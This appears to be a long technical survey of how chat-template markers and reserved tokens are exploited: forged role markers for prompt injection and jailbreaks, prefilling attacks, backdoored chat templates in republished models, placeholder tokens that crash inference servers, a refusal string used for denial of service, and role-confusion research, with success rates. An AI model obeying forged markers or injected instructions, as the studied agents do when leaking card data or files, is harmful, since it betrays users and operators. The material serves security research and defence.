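| In the user's question, as one token | 88.8% | 38.0% |
| In the user's question, as subwords | 97.3% | 77.7% |

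Typing the token did not unlock the hazardous answers, probably because the model had learned to give them only when the token came directly before the reply. But it did make the model refuse harmless questions more often. A Llama model refused 99.2% of questions on unrelated subjects when the token appeared in the question. Someone might stop an assistant from working by putting the token in a web page it reads.

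The protection also depends on who can write the start of the reply. If a service lets customers supply the first words, they could put the token where it works, unless the software removes it. Jain and colleagues identified the same risk for their respond token. Lee and colleagues did not test a user message that contains both the token and an imitation of the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

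A provider that doesn't need the bad token in its public service can delete the token's rows from the public copy of the model. If it needs the bad mode for research, it can keep the complete model on a separate server. If the token stays in the public model, the provider has to remove it from users' requests, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest for their password, and prevent the model from generating it. These measures only stop the token itself from triggering the misbehaviour. Ordinary text that resembles the bad training data may also trigger it, and a filter can't block every mention of fish or every request for a Python string, so the provider also has to test the model on such text.

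### A bad token in open weights

Anyone who downloads a model controls its input, so the provider's filters no longer help. If the release includes the bad token's row, they can find the token in the vocabulary file and insert its id. They can usually remove safety training anyway, but with a working bad token they only need to add one number to the input. Lee and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover this case.

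Deleting the row before release makes misuse harder but leaves the behaviour in the rest of the model. In Africa and Holmes's method, the missing part is two vectors totalling about 20 kilobytes, so a leak of one small file would be enough to restore the trigger.

An attacker without that file can still use the weights to search automatically for a prompt that brings out the behaviour. Africa and Holmes tried this on their sports models, with the token's row removed. The best prompts produced believable dangerous advice in 71% of Gemma's answers, 42% of OLMo's and 4% of Qwen's, compared with at most 16% for the original models. The prompts asked for bad advice outright, and the models' internal states stayed unlike the state that the token produces. The search had found another way to produce the same behaviour, so deleting the row doesn't reliably prevent it.

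Triggers made of ordinary words may also leave traces in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes recovering part of the trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model with 360 million parameters. Two versions of the method succeeded for all six phrases tested, and a third succeeded for four. A developer who trains a model with an English inoculation prompt therefore can't assume the prompt will stay secret after release.

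For open weights, removing the behaviour itself is safer. GRAFT, a method by Ward and colleagues, lets harmful examples change only a separate set of added weights, which the developer deletes before release. When Africa and Holmes attacked GRAFT models with automatically found prompts, at most 2.5% of the answers contained believable dangerous advice. But the harmful examples also taught the useful habit of including historical background. Gemma did this less often after GRAFT than after training with the hidden token (13% of its sports answers, compared with 89%), while OLMo did it more often (76%, compared with 49%).

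A bad token from conditional training would be harder to remove this way, because the model learns from the labelled text throughout pretraining and ordinary conditional training leaves no separate set of weights to delete. Korbak and colleagues prevented their models from generating the bad token, but hostile prompts still made them produce some bad text. Deleting the token's row would not stop those prompts, because they work without it.

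## How outside text becomes a control token

A provider that keeps a powerful reserved token in its model must ensure that only its own software can insert it. This is hard because many serving systems join the developer's markers and everyone else's text into one string before the tokenizer produces any ids. The tokenizer can then give characters in outside text the same id as a marker from the template.

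### From a request to token ids

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on a model with Qwen's chat format, and a customer asks where a parcel is. The question goes through four steps:

1. The application sends the server a list of two messages, the shop's instructions with the role "system" and the question with the role "user". Role and content are separate fields, so nothing in the content can change the role.
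2. The chat template turns the list into one string with five markers, two around each message and one that opens the reply.
3. The tokenizer replaces the exact spelling of every added token with its id and splits the rest into subwords.
4. The model receives the ids.

Suppose the customer's question continues with the text of a closing marker and an opening marker, then the word "system" and a new instruction. The request still contains two messages, but after step 2 the string has seven markers and can exactly match the string the template would write for three messages, the last of them from the system. At step 3 the tokenizer gives the customer's two markers the same ids as the five genuine ones. No later program can correct this from the string alone, because the string doesn't record who wrote which part.

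A server can avoid the problem by encoding the template's markers as reserved ids and the same characters in untrusted text as subwords. In August 2024, Willison passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and wrote that "many implementations fail to do this". Karpathy compared the flaw to SQL injection, an attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a badly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks. If that text contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the value and may run what follows as a command.

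Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's values to the database separately. The database follows a fixed grammar, so it treats those values as data. This remedy only partly carries over to language models, because a model learns its grammar from examples. It may not respond to a forged marker that has the right id, and it may respond to one that is encoded as subwords.

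### Users who type or remove markers

The simplest attacker is a user of a chat service who wants an answer the model would normally refuse, or who wants to override the developer's instructions. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected over 126,000 attacks on such instructions from an online game. Each player protected an imaginary bank account with instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and other players tried to make the model write "access granted".

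Some players discovered the spelling of OpenAI's turn markers. They put the opening marker at the start of an attack, hoping the model would treat the defender's instructions as unrelated text. Defenders could ask the model to write the closing marker, which often caused an error in OpenAI's service partway through the reply and could stop an attack from succeeding. OpenAI's interface accepted structured messages and should not have let players enter either token. Toyer and colleagues concluded that resistance to prompt injection depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

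A year later, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, pointed out that a chat template binds the model but not the user. They write an ordinary prompt with one message as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here b and e are the markers that open and close a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the roles of the user and the assistant, m is the message, and ⊕ joins the parts. One of the paper's attacks removes everything except m. Another, known as prefilling, adds the first words of a compliant reply after r₂. Red flag tokens and safety verdicts were later designed to resist prefilling.

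They tested both attacks with 520 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the replies. Meta's Llama 3 gave no harmful replies with the ordinary template. It gave them 50.0% of the time when the markers were removed, and 84.2% of the time when the prompt already contained the start of a reply. The success of the first attack, which removes reserved tokens, suggests that the model had learned to refuse mainly inside the template. Training a model on such attacks made it more resistant but considerably less helpful.

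Both attacks can work even when the tokenizer never mistakes typed text for a marker. The attacker needs either control of the raw prompt, which anyone running the model has, or a service that lets users write the start of the reply. At the time, Google's and Anthropic's interfaces did not let users remove the markers, but the second attack still worked on their models. It raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to 24.2% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.1% to 83.5% for Gemini Pro.

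### Web pages and tool results

An agent reads outside text, so anyone who can edit a web page, send an email or write a product review can put a forged marker in front of the model without an account on the service. Models usually give tool results the least authority, but a forged marker can make part of a result look like a message from the user or the developer. If the attack works, the attacker can use the agent's tools to send messages or money with the victim's permissions.

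Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much forgery adds to an ordinary prompt injection. The plain version was an order to ignore all earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's task. The forged version used the same words but put the order inside an imitation system message and the task inside an imitation user message. Both versions appeared in a tool's output. One of the two test suites, AgentDojo, covered banking, travel booking and a workplace chat service, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed every step of the attacker's task.

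The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo. The last column shows the results when the researchers spelled the model's own template with look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

| Model | Plain text | Model's own template | Most effective template from another model | Own template in look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 47.0% | 17.5% |
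| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 15.5% | not tested |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 6.7% | not tested |

On average, using the model's own template raised the attack's success rate from 5.18% to 32.05%, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on the other test suite, InjecAgent. The gpt-oss result is the most striking because that model almost never obeyed the plain version. Resistance to ordinary prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to resistance to forged markers. The attacks also harmed users when the attacker's task failed. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of users' tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain injection and 28.3% with forged markers.

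Forged markers also let an attacker invent a conversation. Chang and colleagues wrote seven-turn dialogues in which a fake assistant had already agreed to the harmful task. Compared with a shorter forgery, this raised the attack's success rate on AgentDojo to 80.5% for Qwen3 but lowered it to 13.9% for Kimi K2.

When look-alike characters replaced those in the markers, the attack did about as well as plain text. The markers still looked the same to a person, so visual resemblance isn't enough to produce their effect. But this test doesn't show how much of that effect depends on the reserved id, because the swap also replaces the marker's usual subwords with unusual ones. Zhan and colleagues ran a cleaner test that kept the characters and changed only the ids.

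The results with other models' templates are easier to interpret. Qwen3 was highly vulnerable to injections in Kimi K2's template, which contains one of Qwen3's real markers because both templates close a turn with the same string. Qwen3's template shares no marker with that of gpt-oss, yet using it raised the success rate on gpt-oss from 0.3% to 10.8%, so an imitation made entirely of ordinary text can evidently have some effect. It can also make an attack less successful. On InjecAgent, Llama 4 followed the plain injection 50.1% of the time but followed the one in Qwen3's template only 22.2% of the time.

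Chang and colleagues also changed 10% of the template's characters at random, to see whether an attack could get past a filter that looks for exact markers. The altered versions still did better than plain text on all three models tested. Some markers probably survived unchanged, though. If each of the twelve characters in Qwen3's opening marker has a 10% chance of changing, the whole marker stays intact about 28% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that altered markers work.

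All these models ran on commercial hosts, which tokenized the messages. The success rates therefore depend partly on how each host encoded typed markers, and a host that encodes them differently could get different results from the same model.

### When outsiders can't see the template

Anyone can read an open-weight model's template and list of reserved tokens in its published files. An attacker can run the tokenizer locally and check exactly which ids a piece of text produces. The target is usually someone else's product built on the same model. A company that offers its model only as an online service can keep this information private, because outsiders don't see the formatted string or token ids between their message and the reply.

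Keeping a model's chat template secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can guess it. Chang and colleagues tried the templates of open models on three closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed 6.4% of plain injections on AgentDojo, but 40.1% of those written in the template of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. The rate for xAI's Grok-3 rose from 8.2% to 37.0% when the injections used the template of Grok-2, its open predecessor. The researchers infer that companies use similar templates for their open and closed models.

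The evidence for this is mixed. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only 10.3% of the time with the template of Google's open Gemma 3, compared with 8.2% for plain text, and Qwen3's template did almost as well. On InjecAgent, Grok-3 was most vulnerable to Gemma's template, which comes from another company. An attacker who guesses a template can therefore succeed without matching the company's own format.

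An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can also combine several templates in one message. This worked better than plain injection on all three open models that Chang and colleagues tested. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated search achieved an average success rate of 79.76% across seven closed-source agents.

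The main advantage of a hosted service is that the provider runs every step from the request to the token ids, so it can fix an encoding mistake once for all its customers. With an open-weight model, each operator has to configure the server correctly.

### A template changed before download

An attacker can also use the template itself. For many downloaded models, the template is a small program that is stored in the same file as the weights and runs on every request. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who changes this program in a popular model and republishes the file. People have reason to download such copies, because companies often release only full-size models and volunteers make the compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. In April 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had over 1.8 million files in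 GGUF, the most common format for these versions.

The researchers added fewer than ten lines to each template. These lines check whether the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. If it does, the template writes a hidden instruction at the start of the system message. Otherwise, it produces the same string as the original template. The attacker picks a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, such as a polite request for a careful answer, so the attacker doesn't have to be present to trigger the instruction.

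In this attack, the attacker's words follow the genuine system marker, not a forged one, so they have full authority even if the server encodes all user text safely. The effect resembles that of a sleeper agent, but the attacker doesn't train the model, and the trigger is in the template's readable text rather than the weights.

Fogel and colleagues tried the method on eighteen models from seven families. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and hardly changed when it was absent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become, a model normally answered a priest, but with the hidden instruction it answered a doctor, just as fluently.

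In another experiment, the instruction told the models to add a link chosen by the attacker. They did so 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and 67% when it was encoded. The study's summary gives the success rate as above 80%, which fits the first two versions but not the third. No model produced the link without the phrase.

The choice of inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its replies, made little difference. Three of the models ran on four engines, and the results differed by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising, since each engine runs the altered template and passes the same string to the model.

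Agents were vulnerable too, though the attack's success varied by model. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded 69% of the time with gpt-oss-20b and 61% with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues don't regard Qwen3 as safer, because in most of the failed attacks it either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In a demonstration with a shopping agent, the altered template made the agent send the customer's card details to a server run by the researchers in all four trials that reached the checkout. The purchase then went through as usual, so the customer would not have noticed the theft.

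The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. A completed security scan of one of them raised no warning, because the scanners look for malicious code and the template contained only ordinary template commands. When the study appeared, neither Hugging Face nor the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, had committed to a fix. An operator can find the extra lines by comparing a downloaded template with the original publisher's, but the comparison also flags the many harmless changes people make to templates.

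### Text that crashes the server

Some reserved tokens carry information for the serving software as well as the model. When a user sends a picture or video to a model that accepts it, the server puts placeholder tokens into the sequence and later replaces their vectors with ones computed from the file. The software is therefore designed for sequences in which each placeholder belongs to a real file.

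*Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, described how typing the placeholder without sending a file can crash the software that runs the model. vLLM, a widely used inference engine, counted the video placeholders among the ids and looked up the size of one video for each. The typed placeholder raised the count to one, but the list of videos was empty, so the lookup failed and a single text message crashed the whole engine. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM kept running in a damaged state after the first such message and crashed on the second. Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers, tried to read memory outside the permitted area and crashed immediately.

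Anyone allowed to send a message can carry out this attack. On a shared server, one user can interrupt the service for everyone else, which a competitor or blackmailer might want to do. The attacker gains no influence over what the model writes. Ding and colleagues also used an automated tool that sends many unusual inputs to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and found none. They could not see the servers' internals during that search, so they recommend a closer look.

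Safety training would not help here, because the failure occurs in ordinary code before the model produces anything. Developers disagreed about how serious it was. By the time of the talk, vLLM's developers had fixed it, as had Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA in their cloud services. Ollama, TensorRT-LLM and two other projects had not replied. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine learning software, did not consider it a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as a problem that affects only the users who cause it.

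### A test string that stopped Claude

A control string doesn't have to be a token. In September 2025, *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, included a long fixed string that made the company's service refuse to continue. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through, and developers could send the string to test how their applications handled the unfinished text without writing a harmful prompt. The page presents the string as text to put in a prompt and doesn't mention a vocabulary entry, so the model probably received it as ordinary subwords while other software recognised it. But it shared the weakness of a badly handled reserved token, since it had the same effect whoever wrote it.

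People soon used the string to keep Claude away from their text. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a personal blog after receiving a lot of spam written by language models. In Aphyr's tests, it worked only when formatted as code, possibly because the software that prepares web pages for the model alters some characters in normal text, so the string no longer matches.

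Others used it against particular targets. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), from an AI agent's blog, reports that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that every scheduled visit to the page then ended the session. Olejnik describes a more damaging possibility: a company uses the model to check documents or source code, and an author hides the string in a footer or a comment, so the review stops before the checks have run. This would help an author with something to hide if the company treated an unfinished review as a pass.

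The refusals could also continue after the first one, so Anthropic told developers to remove the refused message before continuing. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette points out that an application that resends a stored conversation with each request would stay blocked until someone deleted the string. Frichette also mentions a report of the string in malware.

Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, and Anthropic no longer lists it in the documentation. Anthropic could withdraw it because only tests depended on it. A turn marker is much harder to withdraw because the model needs one in every conversation.

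## Why models obey a forged role marker

A forged role marker could work because of its reserved token id or because of its text. The text might be enough by itself if the model treats anything that resembles a new turn as a real one. The distinction matters for defence because a server can change the token ids of outside text without altering its characters, but it can't stop people from writing in the style of a user.

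Most experiments with forged markers don't show whether models respond to the marker's text or its token ids, because they change both together. Chang and colleagues did this when they used look-alike letters.

### The same characters with different ids

Zhan and colleagues kept the characters of the forged text fixed and changed only its token ids. They ran open-weight models on their own server so they could choose the ids. Their test cases came from InjecAgent, in which an agent reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. In 400 cases the instruction was to do something harmful, and in another 400 it was to steal the user's data. The forged text ended the tool result and opened a system turn containing the instruction. An attack counted as successful if the agent's next message called the attacker's tool.

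They encoded each prompt in three ways, all of which decode to exactly the same text:

- In the reserved version, the forged markers get their reserved ids, as they do by default in vLLM.
- In the split version, the forged markers become ordinary subwords.
- In the matched version, the markers keep their reserved ids, but some ordinary words in the tool result are broken into smaller pieces than usual, until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.

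The matched version is a control. Splitting the markers removes the reserved ids, but it also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, depending on the model, and unusual tokenization can change a model's behaviour by itself. The matched prompt has the same number of extra tokens and still has the reserved ids. The identity gap is the difference between the two:

identity gap = success rate when matched − success rate when split

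For harmful actions on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 97.8% of cases when matched and 39.7% when split, so the server could have stopped about 58 of every 100 attacks by encoding the same characters differently. The reserved version succeeded in 98.2% of cases, so the extra tokens by themselves had almost no effect on the attack's success.

The table gives all the success rates. In the "plain words" version, labels such as "System:" replace the markers.

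| Model and attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain words | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful action | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data theft | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, harmful action | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data theft | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, harmful action | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
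| Seed-OSS-36B, data theft | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful action | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, data theft | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

The reserved ids accounted for most of the attack's success on three of the four models, but not on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's gap for data theft was 0.5 points, which is smaller than the 1.4 points by which identical runs sometimes differed. The other seven gaps were statistically significant in every run.

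Zhan and colleagues also checked whether the gap came from disrupting the text near the marker. When they put the extra tokens directly after the marker instead of at the start of the tool result, Llama's gap for harmful actions fell to 44 points, but the other models' gaps changed by less than 5 points. Disruption near the marker can therefore explain only part of Llama's gap and very little of the others.

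### What the text of the marker adds

The advantage of the forged template over plain words has two parts:

matched − plain words = (matched − split) + (split − plain words)

The first bracket is the identity gap, and the second is the template's effect without reserved ids. For harmful actions on Qwen3-8B, the ids contribute 8.1 points of the 63.0-point total advantage, and the text contributes the other 54.9. On GLM-4.5, the ids contribute 60.0 of the 71.1 points. On Llama, the marker's text reduces the advantage by about 12 points, so an attacker whose markers are split into subwords would do better to leave them out.

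The same difference between models appeared when Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, without changing the marker's length or number of tokens. The attack lost 39 points on Qwen3-8B but gained about 3 on Llama. On the other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, it lost less than 10 points.

Qwen3-8B therefore recognises the spelling of its own markers, though mainly when they are tokenised into their usual subwords. When the researchers split the markers into single characters, the gap for harmful actions was 54.2 points, even though the text was identical. This is possibly because the model's training data included chat templates written as ordinary text, for instance in code or documentation, which would have taught it the usual subwords but not the unusual ones.

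The size of the gap also depends on what the attacker writes. With two other forged dialogues, Llama's gap stayed between 54 and 62 points, while Qwen3-8B's was about zero for one and 18.8 for the other. In the dialogue with almost no gap, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time under every encoding, so using the reserved ids could not have raised the success rate much. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points on the original dialogue, so the 8.1-point gap does not hold across the Qwen family.

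The role named in the forged turn made little difference on Qwen3-8B and Llama, where replacing the forged system turn with a forged user turn changed the gap by less than 3 points. On GLM-4.5, the same change reduced the gap for harmful actions from 59.0 to 34.1 points, because a forged user turn worked much better than a forged system turn when the markers were subwords.

### Replacing the vector

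A reserved id affects the model only through the input vector it selects. To test the vector directly, Zhan and colleagues replaced the vectors at the marker positions in 510 harmful-action cases on two models, keeping every token of the reserved prompt in place.

| Vector at the marker positions | Success on Llama-3.1-8B | Success on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
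| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The mean of the marker's subwords | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| For comparison: markers split into subwords | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The other reserved token was the one that precedes program code on Llama and the end-of-document token on Qwen. Neither normally opens a user or system turn. The same vector replaced every opening and closing marker in the forged text, so the model could no longer tell the markers apart by their vectors. The attack still worked almost as well or slightly better.

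Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat the vector as a signal that a new turn with instructions has begun, because chat training includes the markers only at real turn boundaries. Unrelated reserved tokens also work, which suggests that the signal is broader, perhaps only that the text at this point is part of the conversation's structure. The ordinary words around the marker, such as the role's name, would then supply the details.

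Averaging the subwords' vectors did not reproduce this signal. The researchers also looked for the way of splitting each marker into subwords whose average vector was closest to the reserved token's. On three models, including Llama and Qwen3-8B, replacing those subwords with the real token still raised the attack's success by 18 to 47 points. On Llama, choosing the closest split instead of the most distant one made no difference.

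On Llama, the vector of the nearest ordinary token restored the whole attack. A vector therefore doesn't have to belong to a reserved token to have this effect, and an attacker can search for ordinary tokens whose vectors have it. On Qwen3-8B, the nearest ordinary token's vector did no better than the split markers, but the evidence there is weaker because only 10 points separate the best vector from the worst.

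### What chat training changes

If the signal comes from chat training, base models, which have only been pretrained, should not respond to it. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions. Base models don't reliably end their turns, so the researchers couldn't count tool calls. Instead, they added the start of a tool call to each prompt and compared the model's scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool.

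The difference between the two tools' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them. If reserved markers raise that difference by g, they multiply the odds in the attacker's favour by e^g. For example, the average increase for Qwen3-8B after chat training was 0.68, which multiplies the odds by e^0.68, or about 2. The table converts all the averages this way, comparing matched prompts with split ones.

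| Model | Effect of reserved markers on the odds before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | × 1.2 | × 2,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | × 0.6 | × 2.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | × 0.07 | × 1.4 |

Before chat training, the reserved markers gave the attacker little or no help, and in two of the three models they favoured the user's tool. After chat training, they favoured the attacker in all three. This supports the idea that models learn to obey the markers during chat training, although three pairs of base and chat-trained models from two families are too few to show how general the pattern is.

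The multiples predict poorly how often an attack succeeds. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest multiple after chat training but an identity gap of 58.6 points in the main test. The forced beginning may be part of the reason. It presupposes that the model will call a tool, and it was written in Qwen's format for every model, though Seed-OSS-36B uses a different one.

### Reasoning as a substitute for the reserved token

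Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this off, the model's identity gap for harmful actions, which is the difference in success rate between the attack with reserved ids and the split version, grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. The attack with reserved ids became slightly more successful, while the split version's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Many of the failed attacks ended without any tool call. In a run that compared both settings directly, switching reasoning off raised the share of split prompts that produced no call from 25% to 64%.

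A reserved marker apparently makes this model follow the forged turn immediately. When the marker is tokenized as subwords, the model often has to infer from the text that a new turn has started, which reasoning lets it do. So in this setting, reasoning more than doubled the success of an attack without reserved ids. Users and developers might have expected reasoning to make the attack less successful, since it gives the model more chance to notice that the instruction came from a web page or another tool.

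Switching off reasoning had a similar but smaller effect on Qwen3-32B, where the gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5, the gap changed by only 2 to 4 points because the split version rarely worked even with reasoning. In relative terms, the pattern was the same. Switching off reasoning cut the success rate of attacks without reserved ids by 60% to 99%, and that of attacks with them by 5% to 16%.

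### Identity gaps in longer tasks

InjecAgent stops after one tool call, while an AgentDojo task takes several steps. Across 409 combinations of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo, Zhan and colleagues found identity gaps of 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. For harmful actions in InjecAgent, the gaps were 8.1 points on Qwen3-8B and 18.0 points on Qwen3-32B.

Llama's gap was much smaller in AgentDojo than in InjecAgent, partly because fewer AgentDojo attacks succeed at all. On banking tasks, the model followed 19.1% of matched attacks and 6.7% of split ones, a gap of only 12.4 points. But splitting the markers still removed 65% of the successful attacks, compared with 60% for harmful actions in InjecAgent. The effect on Qwen3-8B varied widely between subjects. Splitting the markers reduced the attack success rate from 30.2% to 4.7% on travel tasks, but only from 23.6% to 18.4%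 on banking tasks. The reserved id can determine whether a longer attack works, even for a model that often responds to the text of a marker.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng and colleagues had already tried splitting markers on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion, that the attack depends on the general look of a tag and not on specific special tokens. Breaking the markers into single characters lowered the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the angle brackets with their HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and deleting the brackets lowered it to 0.05%.

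Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, the probability again barely moved, from 99.998% to 99.86%. But when the model wrote its whole reply, the same split made the attack fail in an additional 54% of cases. The probability started so close to 100% that it had almost no room to show a change. On Llama, where it started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. Their version of the measurement also supplied the start of the tool call, so it could not detect cases where the model would have made no call.

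A second measurement by Deng and colleagues does show an effect of splitting the markers. They recorded how much attention the last token of the model's output gave to different parts of the prompt, which measures how strongly the model draws on each part. Splitting reduced attention to the attacker's text from 10.82 to 6.22, but attention to the user's request only from 6.87 to 5.67. Deleting the brackets stopped the attack from working, so they were right that the look of the text matters a great deal to Qwen3-8B, but their results don't show that the token ids are unimportant, even for that model.

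### Text that sounds like another role

The style of a passage can also suggest who wrote it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify a speaker mainly by such cues and rely little on role markers. They measured this with role probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal state at each token to estimate which role the model assigns to that token.

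Ye and colleagues trained their probe on web text that was not conversation, putting each passage inside system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers in turn. Since the words were identical, the probe could only learn what the markers did to the model's internal state. Ordinary conversations would not work because their markers and style nearly always agree. Text marked as a user's tends to contain questions, and text marked as reasoning tends to sound like reasoning, so the probe could learn the style instead of the marker. The researchers also left out the states at the markers themselves and added random filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

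For a token with internal state h, the probe computes

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here w_r is a list of weights and b_r is a number, both learned separately for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness" and define similar scores for the other roles.

The researchers first applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gives advice on growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning. It scored 83% without any markers and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user markers. In that last case, it scored only 2% as user text.

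The tomato test was repeated with 200 conversations and four models from three families. Users' messages inside tool markers still scored 76% to 88% as user text, and at most 20% as tool output. The markers had some influence. On gpt-oss-20b, for example, Userness fell from 99.7% with the correct markers to 87.6% with the wrong ones, but it would have fallen to nearly zero if the markers had determined the role.

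Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent "marked as user text" and "sounds like user text" in the same way. The probes alone can't prove this, because a probe trained on passages that differ only in their markers never learns to ignore style. It might respond to a stylistic feature that doesn't affect which text the model obeys. The probes' scores also predict the models' behaviour, which is stronger evidence.

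### Role confusion and successful attacks

To test the link with behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b Wikipedia pages to summarise. The pages contained a hidden command to send a secret file to an outside server. The command stayed the same, but the researchers wrapped it in 212 different frames. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, others imitated chat formats, and 30 gave no information about a role.

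They then ran 1,000 attacks, keeping the command's wording the same each time, and measured the Userness of those words. The success rate rose almost steadily with the score, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. They call this misreading of the source "role confusion". Simply stating that the text came from the user was often enough to produce it.

Frames that mention the user might simply be more persuasive, whatever the probe measures. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a formula that takes account of the role each frame claimed. For a frame that claims to come from the user, it is

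log-odds of success = −2.16 + 0.84 + 6.01 × Userness

Attacks succeed 33% of the time at a Userness of 0.1 and 62% at 0.3, even when the frames claim the same role. The score therefore helps predict success beyond what the claimed role does. The test doesn't prove that Userness causes the agent to obey, because the researchers changed the text rather than the internal state, and some other property of the frames could affect both Userness and obedience. They also found that an attack imitating a model's own reasoning lost most of its effectiveness when they reworded the same argument in an ordinary style.

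*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides independent evidence. Gupta and Tembey adapted the probes to measure how much injected text resembled system text, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts. They report the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. On Qwen3.6, this probability was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. The difference was smaller on Gemma 4 (0.802 compared with 0.757).

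A method that tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted instruction scored higher on successful attacks, at 0.949 and 0.887. Role confusion is therefore associated with successful attacks in newer models too, but it isn't the best available sign of success. The comparison is also flawed, because Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks to get more successes. They added text that presented the instruction as authoritative, which could have raised the scores by itself. The strengthened attacks made up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen3.6 but 234 of the 569 on Gemma 4.

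Position is another cue to a text's role. When Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations with gpt-oss-20b and shuffled the turns, the earliest text scored close to 100% as system text, whatever it was about. A genuine system message with correct markers, inserted 100 tokens later, scored about 5%. This may explain why models often fail to prioritise system messages, but the experiment used only one model.

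### How far the findings agree

The two lines of work changed different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Ye and colleagues exchanged the genuine markers of one role for those of another and found that this hardly affected whose text the model took a passage to be. Zhan and colleagues compared genuine reserved markers with the same characters encoded as subwords and found that the reserved markers can more than double an attack's success rate. When they also exchanged the roles, the identity gap hardly changed on two of three models.

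Both results would make sense if the reserved token mainly marked the start of a new turn, and the model inferred whose turn it was from style, position and plain statements. A forged system turn usually comes late in a prompt, where the model may not recognise even a genuine system message. That would fit the finding that replacing "system" with "user" has little effect. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for its two parts comes mostly from different models.

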